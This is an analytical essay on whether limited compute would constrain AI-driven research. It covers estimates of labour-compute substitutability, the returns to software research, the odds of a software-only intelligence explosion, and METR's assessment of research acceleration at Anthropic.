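The followers' compute was growing too. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. V4-Pro, some fifteen months later, took about 9.7 × 10^24 by the six-operations rule. DeepSeek's training compute roughly doubled each year, which is slower growth than at the frontier. Its record therefore shows what a laboratory can do with less compute than its rivals, but not what it could do if its compute stopped growing.

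### A slowdown that affects everyone

If compute growth slowed at every laboratory, followers could keep learning from the leaders until they caught up, while the leaders would have to find new methods themselves. Open models might catch up with closed ones during such a slowdown because the leaders would be making less new progress for others to copy.

Methods like DeepSeek's would still help, but estimates of algorithmic progress already include a steady supply of such improvements, so making up for missing compute would take more than that. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve fourfold, making effective compute grow twentyfold. If compute growth then fell to twofold, methods would have to improve tenfold a year to maintain that rate. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two thirds faster than before, and compute for testing new ideas would be growing more slowly.

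A single large discovery could make up for missing compute for a while, as reasoning models did for GPT-5. Laboratories would also have a stronger reason to look for one when compute is short. If Sutskever is right that everyone has been working on the same thing, they may have overlooked ideas that need little compute. But nobody can plan when such a discovery will happen. Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person to take 5 to 20 years. Even the early end of that range, around 2030, is later than when money may begin to limit compute.

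The evidence that ideas can replace compute at the frontier would be stronger if a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute overtook them and stayed ahead after they copied its methods. DeepSeek hasn't done this. In its own paper, it puts V4-Pro about three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

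## If AI systems can do the research, will compute limit what they achieve?

AI systems that do research would probably speed up the search for better methods even without more chips. How much, and for how long, depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Nobody knows either well. The first direct estimates of σ for AI laboratories were 2.6 and roughly zero, from the same data, and they lead to opposite conclusions.

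### A hundred times the labour

Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, Whitfill and Wu's measure of cognitive labour becomes

L = H + A · K_inf / c

Here H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the inference compute that the company gives to research, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs when A is 1. A company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for 99,000 AI researchers has 100 times the labour it had with humans alone. If better methods then halve the compute that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run 198,000 of them.

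The copies still need other chips to run their experiments, so progress may not rise by the same factor. The table below uses the formula for research effort R, holding experiment compute fixed and giving compute and labour equal starting weights (γ = 0.5).

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Ceiling | Compute's share of the marginal value at 100 times |
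|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 | 88% |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 | 72% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None | 9% |

Whenever σ is below 1, research effort can't exceed γ^(1/ρ) times experiment compute, no matter how many researchers there are or how well they think. At σ = 0.5, the first hundredfold increase in the number of researchers brings research effort close to this ceiling, and there aren't enough chips to test the proposals that further copies write.

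For the first hundredfold increase in labour, the value of σ matters less than you would expect from the ceilings. Research effort is 6 times as high at σ = 0.83 and 10 times as high at σ = 1, even though only the first has a ceiling. The gap becomes large only after labour has grown by several more orders of magnitude. Progress may speed up by less than research effort rises. At λ = 0.5, a tenfold rise in effort makes progress only about three times as fast.

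A ceiling on research effort also means progress eventually slows, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose methods were improving threefold a year, λ and β are both 1, and automated researchers immediately raise research effort to its ceiling, where it stays.

| Ceiling on research effort | Improvement in methods after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2× | 5.4× | 12× |
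| 6 | 7.6× | 14× | 34× |
| 32 | 36× | 71× | 177× |
| Old trend, for comparison | 3× | 9× | 243× |

With a ceiling of 2, unlimited AI labour barely improves on the old trend in the first year and falls behind it in the second. With a ceiling of 32, the company makes more than three years' worth of progress in one year, and the old trend would catch up only after four and a half years. But the old trend relied on growing compute, so a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't have followed it.

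### What laboratories' budgets suggest about σ

Laboratories' past spending offers a way to estimate σ. If chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that can easily replace researchers with chips will buy many more chips per researcher. A laboratory that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, this gives

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

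where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories had shifted their spending towards it. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

But researchers in 2024 worked on much larger models than researchers in 2016 did. If experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models to be useful, the relevant price is the cost of one such experiment, which rose faster than wages. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing research compute with the number of frontier-size experiments it could pay for. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from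 zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour and frontier experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

A made-up example shows how the same budget can support both answers. Suppose the price of a FLOP halves while wages stay the same, and a laboratory that used to spend equally on compute and staff now spends twice as much on compute as on staff. It has four times as much compute per employee. Halving the price has quadrupled the quantity, so σ is 2. Now suppose the largest models have also grown eightfold. An experiment on a model of the largest size costs four times as much as it used to, and the laboratory can afford half as many per employee. Quadrupling the price has halved the quantity, so σ is 0.5.

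Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Variation | σ with compute measured in FLOP | σ with compute measured in frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction for outside influences on wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

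They describe the results as qualitatively similar, which is true of the right-hand column. But in the left-hand column, calculating compute prices differently brings σ below 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still allow research effort to rise about 300-fold, so compute would become a serious limit only very late. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too uncertain to show whether σ is above or below 1.

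Whitfill and Wu's weakest data are on research compute. They had one press report, which put OpenAI's research compute at a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. Epoch AI later estimated a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with final training runs taking less than a tenth of R&D compute. Because Whitfill and Wu's method relies on changes over time, a constant error in the ratio would not affect their two estimates, but a ratio that changed over the years would distort both.

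The problem is worse for the estimate based on frontier experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every laboratory has enough for a third of a frontier run, so the number of experiments in the data never changes. Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make the result "badly wrong". They also had to fill in many wages from job adverts and salary websites, and their staff figures don't separate researchers from office workers.

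Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. The FLOP version uses better data, but if it described research correctly, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer. Neither version provides much direct evidence about AI systems that do research, because nearly all the cognitive labour in the data came from people, and the calculation treats them as equally skilled. Whitfill and Wu now want to run randomised trials to measure σ.

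### When progress feeds on itself

Better methods let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can then find more methods. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β.

Suppose for the moment that AI systems do all the research and that thinking is the only input. Research effort is then proportional to A, and the Jones equation becomes

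(dA/dt)/A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as methods improve. An r above 1 is the condition for a software-only intelligence explosion. In the equation, A then reaches infinity in a finite time, though physical limits would stop it before that. If r is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the one before.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which the first doubling takes a month and teams don't duplicate each other's work. With r at 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Methods still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, so the loop can bring a lot of progress before it fades. With r at 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months.

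Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r for several kinds of software. The table also includes an estimate for language models from Tadepalli's comparison of published figures.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
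| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| US economy as a whole | 0.3 | |

The chess data are by far the best. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, estimate how much each change improves its play, and Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. For linear programming, vision, reinforcement learning and logic solvers, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress and a count of people who had published on each subject. It therefore gives the chess result more weight, and regards that result as weak evidence against an explosion.

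The chess estimate also measures research effort by the number of tests that developers ran, so it describes the returns to running more experiments. An AI company with fixed hardware would find the number of experiments hardest to increase. Automated researchers could propose many more changes to Stockfish, but they would still need computers to play the test games.

When research needs experiment compute as well as thinking, the condition for an explosion depends on σ. In the notation used here, Whitfill and Wu's conditions are:

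| σ | Condition for an explosion on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) · r > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas must get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because if it held, human researchers alone could start an explosion. At σ = 1, with equal weights, an explosion requires r to be above 2. The central estimate for language models is just below 2, and the slowdown model's figure for OpenAI, 0.95, is well below it.

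Most estimates of r also come from periods when compute was growing quickly, so they may credit researchers with progress that extra hardware made possible. Forethought guesses that r for AI software is between 1 and 4 once improvements after pre-training and entirely new capabilities are included. For fixed hardware, it lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves the question open.

### Getting more from the same chips

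Epoch AI argued that, without a good estimate of σ for AI, forecasters should consider estimates from other industries. One study put σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI concluded that at such a value, a software-only explosion would end before methods had become ten times as efficient. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis of compute bottlenecks, responded that a shortage of experiments probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages.

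Davidson distrusts estimates from factories. The economic estimates he knows of run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would mean ceilings between 2 and 100. But they usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. A sceptic could say this makes the true ceiling uncertain in both directions.

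Economists who look at longer periods tend to find values of σ closer to 1, possibly because companies eventually invent ways of working that suit their new mix of labour and equipment. For factories this takes years, but Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research within days or weeks. They could plan a new way of working that quickly, but if they have to test it in training runs that last a month, thinking faster won't make those runs shorter.

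He also finds the ceilings themselves implausibly low. He asks how much faster methods would improve if a laboratory suddenly had trillions of perfect researchers but only today's chips. He finds a speed-up of less than tenfold implausible and one of less than thirtyfold somewhat implausible, so he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He bases these figures on his own thinking and on conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic can simply accept that the maximum speed is low.

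**Smaller experiments.** Researchers could test ideas on small models and predict how they would perform at full size. Forethought notes that before training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of the model's properties from runs with less than a thousandth of the compute. But it is easier to predict how a known method will scale than whether a new one will overtake it. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute, so a laboratory that ran only small experiments might have passed it over, unless the laboratory also measured how quickly each method improved with size.

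**Better choice of experiments.** Abundant researchers could check every experiment for bugs, choose the most informative ones, stop each one once the answer is clear and study the results in much more depth. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that is right, today's experiment compute can support at least six times the current pace. With equal weights, σ would have to be at least 0.72.

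The sceptic replies that a laboratory can make these improvements only once. If better planning makes each experiment ten times as informative, the ceiling rises tenfold and then stops rising. Each new idea still requires more experiments than the last, so progress slows again. Davidson accepts that progress will eventually slow, but expects a long period of fast progress first.

**Experiments that need less compute.** This is Davidson's best argument, because it changes the condition for an explosion. When methods become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Effective experiment compute then grows with A, as does the number of AI researchers. If both grow at the same rate, doubling A doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1. If the compute needed per experiment falls more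 slowly than the compute needed per AI researcher, experiments again become the limit when σ is below 1.

Cheaper experiments would also mean that the estimate of 2.58 for σ is too high. Whitfill and Wu measured the price of compute by chip rental prices, so they would have missed much of the fall in the price of an experiment. If methods improved twice as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as chips got cheaper relative to wages, the true σ would be about 1.5. Compute and labour would still be substitutes, but weaker ones.

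A sceptic can object that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, and that better methods don't let a laboratory run more of those. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of frontier-size experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet methods kept improving. This is a good reason to doubt that σ is near zero. It is a weaker argument against a value like 0.7, because the number of researchers also grew and could have made up for some of the loss. Some of the measured progress may also have come from the larger runs.

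**Research that needs few experiments.** Laboratories could turn to work that uses less compute, such as better prompts, short additional training, or software that lets a model use tools and check its own work. Davidson argues that only one of these approaches has to succeed. But Forethought points out that researchers could previously look for easy ideas at each new scale of compute, which they couldn't do on fixed hardware. The difficulty of finding ideas might then grow faster than it did in the past. Working around a shortage of experiments would also slow research, even if it didn't stop it.

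Davidson puts the chance of a software-only explosion at 10–40% after accounting for compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, with no new hardware. The low end of his range isn't far from the sceptics' position, and he says he isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree about the conclusion.

Training time could also slow the loop, even with plenty of chips for experiments. Pre-training a leading model can take several months, and many improvements reach the AI systems doing the research only when a new model is ready. Forethought suggests that a laboratory could use more efficient methods to shorten its training runs. If methods became three times as efficient, it could train the same model in one month instead of three. But using the whole gain to save time would leave the model no better, so the laboratory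 has to choose between faster generations and larger improvements in each one.

### Tasks that only people can do

The calculations so far assume that AI systems can do everything a human researcher does. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, but people still do part of the work. Tadepalli models this stage by assuming that AI systems can do a share α of research tasks and only people can do the rest. In the model, the two kinds of task are complements, so a laboratory needs some of each.

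In this model, σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With unlimited AI labour, research effort could rise to at most

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is now the number of human researchers. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, a value he takes from Epoch AI's economic model GATE. If AI systems can do half of the tasks, research effort can then rise to at most about six times what the people could achieve alone. At 90%, the maximum is about 370 times. The human researchers can all concentrate on the remaining tenth of the tasks, and the enormous amount of work on the other nine tenths partly makes up for whatever is still scarce.

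This limit rises each time AI systems learn to do another task, and a company can also raise it by hiring people, but buying chips would not raise it once AI labour is abundant. A shortage of experiment compute, by contrast, would remain even if AI systems could do every task. In a laboratory with too few people, finished experiments would wait for someone to interpret them or decide what to do next, whereas in one with too little compute, researchers would wait for chips.

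Learning new tasks is not enough to cause an explosion, because on fixed hardware a system that can do more kinds of work only spreads the same chips over more tasks. The AI researchers also have to run on less compute, so that the same chips can supply more labour. Tadepalli therefore uses two versions of r, one for efficiency and one for capability, and both must exceed 1.

For efficiency, he divides the growth in what AI systems can do per unit of inference compute by the growth in research effort, which he measures by laboratories' staff. On a logarithmic scale, his central figures are 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 a year for research effort. The ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

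Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI systems can do every task shorter than the horizon and no longer ones. He estimates how research work is spread between short and long tasks from the human completion times of 96 METR tasks. In his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of horizon growth that came from compute, he gets a return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

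These numbers suggest that human-only tasks probably would not prevent an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, though he says this share should not be read as the probability of an explosion. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency didn't. Capability alone grew too slowly in only 7%.

The result for capability relies heavily on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work with a clear measure of success. Tadepalli has to assume that the lengths of these tasks are distributed like the lengths of tasks in AI research as a whole. If the last tasks left to humans are ones like choosing a research direction, they may be hard to automate for reasons that have little to do with length. And if an AI system chose directions better than any person, the model would still treat it as only doing the task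 more cheaply.

The efficiency estimate is even more uncertain, and it accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Tadepalli combines four sources. The main one is the roughly threefold yearly gain from *The Price of Progress*, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Another counts only the improvements from Gundlach and colleagues that help equally at every scale, which amount to 0.09 a year on a logarithmic scale. With that figure alone, the return to efficiency would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. That source measures training efficiency, while the input to the model should be the cost of running AI systems. But in an explosion on fixed hardware, compute would not grow to bring out the benefits of scale-dependent methods, so the low figure may be more relevant than its small influence on the average suggests.

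Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so the 49% is the share of cases in which AI labour could keep accelerating if experiment compute were never a constraint. Accounting for that constraint could only lower the share.

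## What has happened where AI already does much of the research?

Anthropic's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, probably mainly because the company uses AI in its own research. METR reached this estimate after eleven weeks inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. AI labour can evidently speed up research at a company whose compute is still growing. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the speed-up would remain if experiment compute stopped growing.

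### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

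The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and past gains in the efficiency of methods. It also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and some disagreement remained.

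Unreleased models affect the result. Anthropic finished training three between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a steady pace except for one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model.

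The choice of method matters even more. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. When it included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became.

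### How much faster methods improved

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, methods must have sped up more than overall progress did. Suppose methods and training compute each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, which is roughly the industry's split, and training compute kept growing at the same rate. For overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast, methods would have to improve 2.8 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

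| Acceleration of capabilities | Implied acceleration of methods |
|---|---|
| 1.1× (lowest of METR's analyses) | 1.2× |
| 1.4× (with other developers' models) | 1.8× |
| 1.9× (main estimate) | 2.8× |
| 2.9× (highest of METR's analyses) | 4.8× |

Research effort would have to rise by at least as much, and by more if ideas were getting harder to find or teams duplicated each other's work. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because, with diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast.

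### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the estimate is right, then without AI, Anthropic would now be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

The evidence that METR could publish on this point is weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had objected to Anthropic's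 use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

Counts of code have similar problems. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa of METR used the figure to estimate the effect on research. Kwa (2026) finds that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output in every economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and Anthropic's caveat is a reason to doubt the one about quality.

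Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked at an earlier claim that Mythos made employees four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he interprets this as AI being as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. He considered that very unlikely. The model he uses for research effort is

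R = L^0.55 · K^0.45

where L is labour and K is R&D compute, so σ is 1. A fourfold rise in labour at constant compute would then raise research effort only 2.1-fold. That is less than the 2.8-fold rise that METR's main estimate seems to require. Either the newest models have multiplied labour by much more than Greenblatt thought Mythos had, or something else grew too.

Faster growth in R&D compute may explain part of the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. If AI triples labour and the company triples its R&D compute, research effort triples. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the whole acceleration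 to AI and about 36% to R&D compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments.

Tadepalli's argument assumes that Anthropic could get the extra compute at a reasonable price. The company was increasingly able to pay for it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. But chips were scarce in 2026, and Anthropic also needed them to serve customers. If it could add only a little experiment compute, AI deserves more of the credit than Tadepalli gives it.

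METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because they estimate different things. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the additional R&D compute, so METR can reasonably credit AI with most of the acceleration that followed. But if a shortage or a law had kept Anthropic from buying that compute, much of the acceleration would not have happened. Tadepalli's estimate is therefore more useful for forecasting AI progress if compute growth slows. He concludes from it that governments wanting to slow AI progress should restrict R&D compute.

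### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need this information to work out how much progress in methods had sped up and what limited it.

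Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

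Access to the full evidence would not settle everything. METR says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising a company's redactions.

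Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had given the public a lower figure than its private data suggested. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one of the indicators. However, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

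The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The laboratories' own measures

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. The company estimates that Claude "led" less than 1% of this work in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Its own models made the ratings, so the results would be inflated if they judged such work too generously.

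OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. In OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully still needed a person to intervene.

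| Measure | Who measured it, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of benchmark scores | METR, with Anthropic's data | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Research and development led by Claude | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | Under 1% in February, 26% in August 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer | Anthropic, by counting lines | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Productivity with the best internal model | Anthropic's employees, in informal polls | About 12 times |
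| Ability to do tasks of a few days | OpenAI, with its own measurements | Goal reached in September 2026 |

Only the top row measures how quickly the models improve. The others measure how much AI takes part in the work or how much faster people feel they are. Those measures can rise a lot while progress speeds up only a little, for instance if the automated work was never limiting the company's progress. An engineer who writes code eight times as fast may still wait as long for a training run to finish.

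Extrapolating the automation index is risky for the same reason. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, projects that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the index covers only six months, and the remaining tasks may be harder to automate than the first quarter of tasks. Even if the projection is right, progress might not speed up in proportion.

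### Objections from before METR's report

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop from better AI to faster AI research is too weak to produce an explosion. In his reading, OpenAI's results on real research tasks had stayed flat. METR's report answers part of his argument with evidence, from models that outsiders couldn't see in September, that progress at one leading company has accelerated and that AI probably contributed a lot.

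The faster pace doesn't show that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Anthropic's AI systems improved partly because the company trained them with more compute, and the better systems then sped up its research. Together, these effects can double the pace of progress even if, on fixed hardware, each improvement would lead to a smaller one. Progress should eventually settle at a new pace if the loop is weak and keep accelerating if it is strong. METR found signs of a further recent rise, which fit a strong loop slightly better, but a year of data with such wide uncertainty intervals isn't enough to tell which kind of loop this is.

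*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, also appeared in September, but it lacked data on spending on AI agents. METR has now seen Anthropic's spending, though outsiders still can't use that data to work out how much labour the company added.

Cunningham and colleagues described an extreme case in which better methods add nothing until training runs grow. Anthropic was probably not in that case, because its models' capabilities began improving faster even though its training compute did not grow any faster. This is weaker evidence against the milder claim that some methods work best at large scale, because Anthropic's training runs were still growing and part of the measured gain may come from methods that small runs could not have used.

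The result surprised informed observers, which is a reason to take it seriously. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. But the lower end of METR's range is about 1.3, so a forecaster with Greenblatt's view could accept most of the data and still think he was only slightly wrong.

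### Does AI supply the ideas or carry them out?

At Anthropic, AI mostly helps people carry out research that they direct. Employees told METR that the acceleration came mainly from this assistance, not fully autonomous work. METR found that AI systems can't yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life" that suggest such contributions could come soon.

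*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project rather than assist with one. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome, so the failure was not limited to one company's model.

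Two papers are a small sample, and the judges had answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them stricter. Anthropic has since trained stronger models. But the division between good engineering and unacceptable research fits what employees told METR.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) found a more favourable result for AI when they studied seven alignment failures, or ways a model doesn't behave as its developers intended. The best methods that automated researchers found outperformed ideas from 28 people. This is evidence that AI systems can find new methods, not just implement known ones, at least when a test can show which method works better.

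Comparing AI systems with human researchers by their best results favours whichever side can test more methods. An AI system that tests hundreds of mediocre ideas may find a better one than a person who thinks carefully and tests three. The system would then have replaced some thinking with experiments, which is the opposite of what a laboratory short of compute needs. The comparison could show that the AI systems had better ideas only if both sides had the same amount of compute for testing.

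The difference between the two studies probably comes more from the type of problem than from the models. In the study of alignment failures, a score could identify the best method. The agents did badly in the open-ended project, where someone has to decide whether an experiment answers the question and whether the answer is interesting. Much of the work on training large models lies in between, since prediction error is easy to measure but a full-size test is expensive.

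If people still have to choose research directions and judge results, their limited time could cause Anthropic's acceleration to level off, even if the company had all the compute it wanted.

### What the acceleration says about σ

METR saw no sign that methods, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The finding also doesn't mean that AI labour can replace experiment compute, because a company that needs both won't notice a bottleneck if it can buy enough chips to keep up with its AI researchers.

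The table below shows how much labour Anthropic would have needed to triple its research effort, a slightly larger increase than the 2.8-fold rise calculated above, for different values of σ. It uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute.

| σ | Labour needed if experiment compute stayed the same | If it doubled | If it tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Impossible | 5.1× | 3× |
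| 0.7 | 15× | 4.4× | 3× |
| 0.83 | 9.2× | 4.3× | 3× |
| 1 | 7.4× | 4.2× | 3× |
| 2 | 5.4× | 4.0× | 3× |

If experiment compute tripled along with labour, the acceleration would fit every value of σ, including zero. If it doubled, the required labour would differ too little between the rows to detect with any existing measure of productivity. The rows differ clearly only in the column with constant compute, and Anthropic's compute was almost certainly not constant, since the company has been looking for more all year.

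The staff polls are too weak to establish whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes. If experiment compute had stayed constant while research effort rose 2.8-fold, a 12-fold increase in employee productivity would imply a σ of about 0.7, making them complements. The earlier answers implied a sixfold increase, which would put σ at about 1.1 and make them substitutes. METR considers both answers very weak evidence, and any growth in experiment compute would change these estimates of σ.

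Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much its experiment compute grew after October 2025. If that compute hardly grew, a near-tripling of research effort would require a σ of at least about 0.6, which would rule out the most pessimistic forecasts about automated research. If it grew as fast as AI labour, the past year would provide almost no evidence about what happens when chips run short.

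## How soon would someone else have had the same idea?

If many teams are looking for the same result, someone else would probably find it within months. For an ordinary scientific result, that could take decades, because usually few others are looking. AI researchers increasingly work on the same topics, which shortens the wait for a second discovery of popular ideas and lengthens it for the rest.

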